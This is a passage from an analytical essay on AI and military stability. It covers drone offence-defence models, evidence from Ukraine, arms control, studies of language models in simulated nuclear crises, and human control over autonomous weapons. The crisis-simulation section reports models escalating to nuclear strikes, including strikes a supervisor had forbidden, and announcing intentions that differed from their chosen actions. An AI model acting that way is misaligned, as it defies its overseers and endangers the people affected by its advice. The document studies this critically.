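where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of interceptors, *P* the chance that an interceptor works and *Q* the chance that a missile which gets past the defence hits its target. The formula applies when *D* is a multiple of *A*. If both double, *D*/*A* stays the same and the number of hits doubles.

Ground invasions work differently in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The attacker can strike at any of several points, and the defender does not know which, so it spreads its forces evenly. Only a limited number of troops can fight effectively at one point. Suppose there are ten points with room for ten brigades each, and the attacker loses two brigades for every one it destroys. If each side has ten brigades, the defender has one at each point, so the attacker can send all ten to a single point, lose two and get eight through. If each side has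 50, the defender has five at each point, and the attacker loses all ten of the brigades it can send to one point in destroying them.

| Size of each side's force | Brigades that break through | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

In the ground model, growth on both sides helps the attacker until the defence has no gaps left to exploit, and then helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with so many interceptor missiles that nothing got past, partly because the missiles would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain". Until it happens, larger swarms on both sides would probably help the attacker. However, they considered only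 defence by other drones, and guns or jammers that stop many drones at little cost would change the result.

An advantage for the attacker would not necessarily leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little military spending. They do worst when the attacker has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes heavy spending and the wars that still occur are large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely but short. The model measures costs to states, and a short war may be little better than a long one for a country that loses it, because conquest can end a state altogether.

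### Constant surveillance and the defender

AI may also strengthen the defence. A large attack requires gathering troops, fuel and ammunition close together, and software that searches drone video and satellite images all day should detect them. A defender with warning does not have to spread its forces evenly. In the ground example with 10 brigades on each side, it could move five to the threatened point, and the attack would fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the Allies succeeded in Normandy in 1944 partly because a deception campaign kept German forces spread along the coast. Such a deception would be harder against an enemy that watches every port every hour.

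But the attacker can also watch the defender, and its drones can hit reserves on open roads before they reach the threatened point. A defender that relies on its sensors also gives the attacker a strong reason to blind them in the first hour, which could make striking first more valuable than when both sides saw less. *Strategic Stability in Europe* cites a definition from the end of the Cold War under which a stable relationship can become unstable as reaction time decreases. If software lets an attacker plan and launch an operation in two days instead of two weeks, the defender may see the preparations but have too little time to respond.

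### Fewer soldiers at risk

Democratic leaders in particular hesitate to start wars that will kill many of their own soldiers. If machines do more of the fighting, attacking carries less political risk for them, and they may do it more often. Conventional forces are not stable when leaders can start a war with little political risk, even if the war would be slow.

Amy Zegart of Stanford University drew a different conclusion in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020). She argued that a state's threats are easier to believe when it can fight cheaply, because it can keep fighting for a long time. Theorists had assumed that threats to use drones are weak, because a state that risks only machines shows little resolve. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals impressed them less than theorists had assumed.

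Suppose a government values protecting an ally at 50 but would lose 80 by doing so. A rival has good reason to doubt its promise to defend the ally. If uncrewed forces reduce the government's losses to 30, the promise becomes believable and the rival may never attack. But the same machines may also reduce the rival's losses from invading from 80 to 30. The net effect depends on whose losses fall further. Zegart's survey measured officers' opinions, and officers who find a threat credible in a questionnaire may still advise their government to test it. A government that fights with drones may also still suffer casualties, since the enemy has drones too.

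### Hidden software and arms limits

Rivals can count an armed force's tanks by satellite, but they cannot tell from outside how good its software is. Two drones that look identical may differ in whether they can recognise a decoy or fly through jamming. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that AI's effect on the military balance depends on culture and doctrine as well as technology, so even a rival that obtained the code would not know how well the troops used it.

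Uncertainty of this kind can lead to war when both sides are optimistic. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a war would cost each of them 5. Each expects to gain 55 from fighting, or 110 between them, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. If they agreed on the odds, their expected gains would total only 90, and they could find a settlement that both preferred to war.

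Uncertainty about the quality of a rival's weapons can also drive an arms race, even if neither side wants an advantage. A state might face 1,000 enemy drones and know only that each is between one and four times as effective as its own. Under the square law, it needs 1,000 drones to match them in the best case and 2,000 in the worst. A cautious government buys 2,000. Its rival, equally unsure how good their software is, then wants 4,000.

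Secrecy does not always have this effect. In Abbink, Dong and Huang's laboratory game, players who could not see each other's weapons deterred attack more successfully. A government that doubts its estimate of a rival's software might likewise decide against attacking. Wars, exports and exercises also reveal something about the software's quality, but often only after a government has decided what to buy.

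Arms control is harder to apply to small drones than to tanks. The CFE Treaty defines a battle tank partly by a weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres, both of which an inspector can measure. The treaty's limit on rotary-wing aircraft covers only those with guided weapons and an integrated aiming system, so a four-rotor drone that drops ordinary grenades would not count toward any of its ceilings. Negotiators could write a new category for such drones, but enforcing it would be harder, since small workshops can assemble them from parts that hobbyists also buy.

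Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare software with missiles in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish banned Soviet SS-20s from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. No measurement of an AI system shows as conclusively what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz find a closer parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a formal verification regime. Private firms do much of the research in that field, many countries have the necessary skills, and most of the technology has civilian uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be an even harder case.

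As a possible remedy, Fujimoto and Benz propose research into limits on military AI's computing power, which inspectors can measure. They present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis. It looks weaker for drones than for large planning systems, because a drone's target-recognition program can run on a small chip and needs relatively little computing power to train. They also acknowledge the old objection that the openness needed to verify an agreement may expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

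Limits on AI weapons could be useful even if inspectors cannot read the software. The CFE treaty worked by restricting how much heavy equipment could be near a potential front, and its inspectors did not measure the skill of tank crews or the quality of their fire-control computers. A future agreement could similarly restrict launch vehicles, drone carriers and large stockpiles. It would leave out the smallest drones, thousands of which fit into a few ordinary lorries, so it would reduce the danger of invasion more than the danger of sudden raids.

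### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of these arguments because both armies use cheap drones in very large numbers. But people still fly most of them, so the war provides more evidence about the effects of surveillance and large numbers of cheap weapons than about the effects of AI.

Reuters estimates that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. This lethality could favour either attack or defence, since a drone can kill a soldier in a trench as well as one crossing a field. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of Britain's Royal United Services Institute attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. But they also reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on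 the part of the front and the operator's skill. At a failure rate of 70 per cent, a $500 drone still costs only about $1,700 per hit.

Jamming causes many of these failures. Both armies have responded with drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, and with software that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. The fibre limits range and can snag or break. Neither side has kept a technical lead for long, so a plan for quick victory that relies on one is risky.

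Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of CSIS estimate in *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (2026) that Russia's main offensives since 2024 have advanced between 15 and 70 metres a day on average, which is at most about 25 kilometres a year. They put total Russian casualties since 2022 at nearly 1.2 million. Large numbers of cheap weapons have not given Russia a quick victory on the ground or spared it heavy casualties. These losses also suggest that some governments will continue a war however many soldiers they lose.

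The air war looks more like the interceptor example. Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian drones and decoys in one night in September 2025. It said it had shot down or jammed 747 of them (92 per cent) and that 54 had hit. These are a belligerent's own figures, but they show how an effective defence can still let through dozens of weapons against a large enough attack. Ukraine has since made more use of interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, less than the long-range drones they target, so the defender does not always pay more.

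Surveillance has not ended surprise attacks either, though winning a war by surprise is evidently much harder than carrying out a surprise raid. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and took territory within days, although drones and satellites had monitored the front for more than two years. In June 2025 Ukraine used lorries to carry 117 small drones close to air bases deep inside Russia, where they attacked strategic bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Both operations succeeded at first, but neither came close to ending the war, and Russia later retook most of the ground in Kursk.

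Scholars disagree about whether drones caused the deadlock. Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need support from other forces. They also described a continuing contest between hiding and finding, which fits the use of optical fibres and interceptor drones well. But they studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where the important drones were larger and far fewer than those now over Ukraine. Their evidence therefore applies less to small drones that armies expect to lose by the thousand.

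Stephen Biddle of Columbia University argued more broadly in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that how armies use terrain, reserves and combined arms matters more than new equipment. In the first year and a half of the war in Ukraine, both sides' offensives had very different results with similar technology. Ukraine broke through quickly near Kharkiv in September 2022, where the Russian line was thin, but failed in the south in 2023 against deep, well-prepared defences. Mearsheimer, in *Bound to Lose*, also explained the 2023 failure without reference to a drone revolution. He saw it as an attempted blitzkrieg that had virtually no chance against the Russian forces opposing it, and wrote that the nine brigades NATO had armed and trained for it suffered badly.

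Drones became much more numerous after Biddle wrote, and the slow advances of 2025 fit the claim that drones now make movement near the front extremely dangerous. The slow advances also fit his explanation, because mines, fortifications and shortages of trained infantry slow an attacker too. A fairer test would compare sectors with similar defences and terrain but different numbers of drones. Both sides of this dispute agree that a prepared defender is hard to defeat quickly, which is important for conventional stability.

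A slow war does not prove that deterrence works. Russia's leaders appear to have expected a quick victory when they invaded in February 2022, and they acted on that expectation. The deadlock that followed may deter other governments that expect their own wars to go the same way, but it will not deter one that thinks its software is better or its neighbour less prepared.

### China and the United States

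The Chinese scholar Haotian Qi applied such concerns to China and the United States in 2021. He started from the standard game-theory result that rivals cooperate more easily when they expect to meet again. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each side, a surprise attack brings 5 once, and the hostility that follows is worth 1 a year. If there is an 80 per cent chance each year that the relationship continues, restraint is worth 15 in total and attacking 9. If the chance falls to 40 per cent, restraint is worth 5 and attacking about 5.7. Qi feared that AI could lower that chance by making weapons so fast and precise that one round of fighting might decide the outcome.

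Qi also expected AI's weaknesses to cause trouble, such as when software cannot tell a bluff from the start of a real attack. He thought simulations might help by showing leaders where a crisis could lead, but that the two armed forces talked too little to settle their differences over what the technology would do.

His argument about a shorter future depends on the first round being decisive. The war in Ukraine suggests that it usually would not be, even after successful surprise attacks. The United States and China also have large industries and nuclear weapons, so each would still have to deal with the other long after an opening strike.

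Taiwan is a harder case because China might hope to win there before American forces arrived in strength, the fait accompli that Gerson describes. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, too far for most of the short-range drones that dominate the Ukrainian front. An invasion fleet would have to gather in ports and cross open water, where sensors could follow it and longer-range drones and missiles could attack it. Surveillance and large numbers of cheap weapons should favour the defender here. But a blockade of the island or a barrage against its bases could exhaust Taiwan's interceptors before outside help replaced them. The size of its interceptor stocks and the speed at which its partners could deliver more may therefore matter as much as the quality of either side's AI.

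## How language models behave in simulated crises

A government facing a blockade of Taiwan would ask its staff for possible responses and how Beijing might react to each. Some of them could now ask a language model. Elbaum and Panter (2025) write in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that developers are already building tools to help senior officials with scenario planning and courses of action. Researchers have therefore begun to test what the models recommend, mostly by having them play or advise national leaders in invented crises.

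### How the experiments work

A language model reacts only to text, so researchers have to describe the whole crisis in writing. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues developed the best-known design in 2024. One model plays eight countries, each with its own history and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, it picks actions for every country from a list of 27 that ranges from opening peace talks to launching a nuclear attack. A separate call to a language model then produces a summary of the consequences, which a program adds to the next day's instructions. Because the output is partly random, Rivera's team ran each simulation ten times.

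To compare runs, the researchers give each action an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack. They chose these weights themselves. Because the scores are added together, a country that opened peace talks thirty times and then launched one nuclear attack would end on zero, so readers also need a count of violent actions. A model "chooses" an action only in the sense that it produces the action's name.

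Rivera's team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat. All five escalated early on, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, but most of the models took violent or nuclear action on rare occasions. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it towards the answers those people prefer.

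The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues asked national-security experts and OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to respond to a fictional US–China crisis with no nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and were significantly affected by changes to the scenario.

All of these models are several generations old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. In those simulations, better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour, which included nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

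### A game that rewards escalation

The most widely noticed results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all, and each model faced itself once.

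In every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave them values from −95 to 1,000, with the first nuclear strike on a military target at 450, but the models saw only the verbal descriptions. At nuclear levels, each action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally raised by one to three steps, and the opponent did not learn that this was an accident.

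In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the range includes two threats, at 850 and 950, so nuclear weapons may have been used in fewer games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step in the other two cases and an accident raised it to all-out war, though some of his footnotes describe these as choices too.

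Nuclear use made the opponent back down in only 4 of the 28 cases that were followed by another turn. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 7 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 or higher every time and won six out of eight. Payne draws the sensible lesson for safety testing that a model can look restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another.

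The game's rules explain part of these results. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that made concessions was therefore likely to lose, even if it had avoided a disaster. Nuclear combat reduced both sides' forces, but the rules did not account for civilian deaths. A human player trying to win would also have had little reason to choose any of the eight concessions.

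The wording of two scenarios also comes close to a request for nuclear use. In one, the leader reads that the enemy may launch a massive nuclear strike within hours, that whoever strikes first will probably survive and dominate, and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". This puts the probability of an enemy attack near 1 and makes striking first much better than being struck, so Schelling's reasoning about the first-strike threshold favours an attack. Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of this scenario. But the text did not dictate that choice, since Claude received the same warning, noted significant intelligence gaps and opened by sending its forces back to their starting positions.

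The effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from that of the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines were about scarce minerals, a nuclear first strike, regime survival and a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate the effect of time, but he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier first-strike games that had no enforced deadline, which suggests that time pressure matters. He also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that newer models may behave differently.

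### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by inserting the names of different countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reshuffled each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

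In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five courses to a nuclear-armed state: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

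The models often contradicted themselves when the researchers asked the same question again.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agreed | Escalation prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
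| All models | 43% | 24% |

Gemini was the most consistent model, but it was not always restrained. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58 per cent), and it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent). Its frequent restraint in crises did not carry over to arms control, where it advised against cooperating with agreements in 69 per cent of its answers.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the prompt did. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate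 by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts, which may also have affected their results. They report that in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent got some models to advise a nuclear strike much less often by having them reason in Japanese instead of English. The Jensen study also lacks answers from human experts, so it can compare the models with one another but cannot show whether the models are more or less warlike than the officials they might advise.

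### Why the results conflict

Payne's 95 per cent and the benchmark's 2 per cent look irreconcilable, but Payne counts games and the benchmark counts answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 choices in each. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48,

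or 48 per cent. The reverse calculation is also instructive. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn, out of roughly 650 choices in total. Even if every choice on the last turn of a game had also been at that level, the share would be between 4 and 11 per cent. That is still well above 2 per cent, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so newer technology does not explain the rest of the gap. The task is a more plausible explanation, because a model that answers one question has no losing position to recover from and gains nothing by escalating further than an opponent. The comparison is less clear for Claude and Gemini because the benchmark used different versions of both. Claude was hawkish in Payne's games and restrained in the benchmark, and the rules, the newer version or both could explain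 the difference.

Differences in the options given to models may explain another disagreement between studies. An earlier benchmark by Benjamin Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter describe, put 400 foreign-policy scenarios to seven models and found them most aggressive when acting for the United States or Britain. In the nuclear benchmark, most models were least likely to choose nuclear options when acting for the United States. The earlier scenarios covered intervention and the use of force in general, for which the United States is unusually well equipped, while a state with weak conventional forces has more reason to make nuclear threats. The two studies also tested different models, so this explanation is a guess.

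The fixed options also affect how willing to compromise a model appears. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions attached. Without that choice, some of those models might have been counted as refusing to cooperate. Payne's models could choose concessions, so a lack of options doesn't explain why they made none. However, each concession meant losing territory, and none could be made conditional on the other side doing the same.

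### Making a model less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter asked whether an ordinary user could reduce escalation without retraining the model. They repeated Rivera's design using its neutral starting scenario and a small open model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times.

One of their methods was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose a model gives negotiation a probability of 70 per cent, a blockade 25 per cent and an attack 5 per cent. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Negotiation rises to 88 per cent, and attack falls to about 0.5 per cent. (In reality the setting applies to each word or word fragment in turn, not to whole actions.)

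The other method was to add fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on escalation. Another told the model to write private notes before it acted on how to balance its aims against the risk of an unwanted reaction. The third also asked for private notes before acting, but on strategies for de-escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
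|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of escalation research | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Notes on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The eight countries took about six nuclear actions over the ten runs without any treatment, and none with the de-escalation notes. Tension still rose over the 14 days under every treatment, but the score on the last day was about 40 per cent lower with the best treatments than with none.

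These are large effects for very little effort, but Elbaum and Panter go too far when they conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one model, which they regard as a hard test because its developers gave it little safety training, but a model that escalates a lot also has more room for improvement. The score measures only escalation, so an adviser who always recommended surrender would have scored very well, and Elbaum and Panter had no way to tell whether the countries achieved their aims.

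Lowering the temperature also makes the model's most likely choice more likely, even when that choice is to attack. If attack had started at 70 per cent in the example above, it would have risen to 88 per cent. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 42 per cent of escalation prompts. At a very low temperature, it would tend to give the same answer every time to each of these prompts, and an officer could easily mistake that consistency for confidence.

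Instructions can also raise escalation scores. If 50 words about de-escalation can more than halve a score, a tired officer who asks for "decisive options" may raise it unintentionally. The pressure sentences in the nuclear benchmark had a similar effect on three models. An armed force that relied on careful wording would have to standardise it and retest it with each new model. The Pentagon aims to deliver new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for this.

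### From a simulated choice to a real war

These experiments point to a real danger only if a model's choices in a simulation reflect a stable tendency, that tendency shapes the advice the model gives a leader, and the leader acts on that advice.

The evidence for a stable tendency is mixed. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly on escalation, so the models have distinct profiles over thousands of answers. But an official may ask only once. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, while a team that asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The profile may also change with the setting, as GPT-5.2's did. A military system adds its own instructions, documents and tools, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately.

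A simulated choice also has no consequences, and the models were trained on Cold War strategy texts that treat small nuclear weapons as usable. Payne raises the possibility that the models are only repeating what those texts say. He answers that the three models behaved very differently when given identical briefings, and that each kept its style on whichever side it played. The briefing therefore did not determine their behaviour, but they might still give different advice about a real crisis, with real intelligence reports in the prompt.

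A model's advice could well reach a leader. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer at the US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The commander might see only the three options that the officer kept. If the model readily suggests nuclear threats, one could influence the commander just by appearing on that list as a normal course of action, without any argument for its merits. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that offer such threats so readily could help to normalise them. However, lawyers and the officer's colleagues would also read the list, and two officers who compared the model's answers might notice that they were inconsistent.

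None of these three studies includes a person who receives the advice, so none tests whether leaders would follow it. Whether they would depends on how far people defer to machines, for which there is separate evidence. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect on human decisions to future research. An experiment could give experienced officials the same crisis, some with advice from an escalatory model, some with advice from a restrained model and some without a model, and compare their decisions.

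No state is known to let a language model decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes it, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of that decision. The experiments therefore do not describe how a nuclear war would start today, but they are more relevant to the work that armed forces already give to AI or may soon give it. In Payne's view, that work could include selecting targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. Errors in such work are less dramatic, and fewer people would check for them.

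### Uses in crisis diplomacy

Language models might also help governments avoid war. A Harvard study group set out to examine AI in military bargaining and crisis diplomacy, and the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* presented its findings in December 2025. The report lists mostly military benefits, such as more accurate targeting and a better picture of the battlefield. It describes no specific diplomatic tool, and it warns that too much automation could leave less room for diplomacy once a crisis begins to escalate.

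Of the benefits it describes, wargaming comes closest to diplomacy. AI can reduce the number of analysts needed to write a scenario, speed up the exercise and suggest moves that nobody had considered. A foreign ministry could use it to rehearse a negotiation many times, with a model playing the other government. Such a system could build on work from 2022, when Anton Bakhtin and colleagues combined a language model with strategic reasoning to reach human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them.

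Payne's games give some idea of how reliable a simulated opponent would be. On a scale that runs to 1,000, Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the other side's actual move 66 per cent of the time. But some of the models' worst errors came just before a deadline, when a diplomat would most need a good forecast. In one game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted another threat. GPT-5.2's next move ended in all-out nuclear war.

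Language models may be safer for drafting compromises than for forecasting an enemy's moves, because negotiators can read and reject a draft before acting on it but can check a forecast only after the enemy has acted. When the models in the nuclear benchmark could propose actions outside the listed options, they suggested conditional cooperation and diplomacy backed by pressure, both of which are common in real settlements.

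## What human control over a weapon means

A staff officer who dislikes a language model's suggestion can leave it out of the briefing, but with a weapon, the chance to object may pass before anyone has seen the target. Philosophers, lawyers and security analysts have therefore tried to specify what a person must know and be able to do for a weapon to be under human control.

### Why the loop labels fall short

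Suppose an operator sees a red box on a screen every 20 seconds and presses a button to approve an attack on whatever is inside it. She does not know what the box contains or why the software drew it, but she would usually be called "in the loop". Now suppose a commander learns from aerial photographs that a valley holds twelve enemy tanks and no villages. He sends a drone that can attack only tanks, only in that valley and only for the next 20 minutes, with its radio off. He would be called "out of the loop", but he knows much more than the operator does about what his weapon will hit.

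The labels also fail to separate what a weapon can do from how an armed force uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack, which puts that person "in" the loop. A change of policy could give the same drones a different label.

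It can be hard to say whether a person chose the target. The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered over a wide area to find cover. If the drones search that area for individual tanks, they may find some that were never part of the formation, and it is doubtful that the operator selected those.

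### Four hard cases

The naval mine is an old weapon and one of the most useful test cases for human control. It can wait for months until its sensors detect the sound, magnetism or pressure of a passing ship. Some mines respond only to certain types of vessel. The American CAPTOR, in service from the late 1970s, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them, but ignored surface ships. But whoever lays a mine, even a selective one, does not know which vessel will set it off.

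The Phalanx, the US Navy's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, has only seconds to act in its automatic mode, but a trained crew is on board and few things that approach a warship at a missile's speed are harmless. Even so, in February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

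The two recent cases come from the war in Ukraine, and both call for more caution than the headlines suggest. The first became public on 10 June 2026, although Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the event to around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that a military unit had tested ten of his quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model found and attacked targets. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The operators had no radio link and no video.

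No outside investigator has examined this test, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee it and that no recording shows the drones attacking. Piloted drones flew over the area later and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The claim that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers is a reasonable inference, but the test took place during a Ukrainian counterattack, when other weapons could have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he benefits if people think they are deadly. But Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, so this would be an odd story to invent at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

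The evidence is better for the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators had wreckage to examine. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that operators had programmed the drone, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station, and that near the station its software chose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks". Ukrainian officials and drone experts base their conclusion on several findings, some stronger than others.

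| What investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering them | A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no link either |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drones could analyse images in flight | What the software did with the images |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drones navigated by landmarks | Whether they also selected targets |
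| Code listing types of object, such as propane tanks | The software could recognise such objects and attack them | Whether it had picked one on this flight |

The terrain images are the weakest sign of autonomy in targeting. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s, but people had chosen their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code seems better proof, since the module is a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars. But the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of the code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also notes that the New York Times article does not include the wreckage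 of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones.

The drone never reached the station. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore probably a navigation error, and a drone with the same flight path and fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall. Investigators have good evidence that an AI selected a target and that the drone killed three civilians, but they have not shown that the selection led to the deaths.

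### What the main accounts require

The British campaign organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It began with two judgements that it expected most people to share. A machine that uses force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any real sense. In a 2016 paper, its director Richard Moyes named four elements of meaningful control:

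- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Article 36 deliberately left states to negotiate how much of each element is enough, but its list already distinguishes the cases. A Phalanx crew has most of what the list requires. Someone who lays a mine may have accurate information about shipping on the first day, but this goes out of date, and after a month they can neither judge who is passing nor intervene. The Ukrainian operators, as Kokhanovskyy describes the test, could not intervene once the link was cut.

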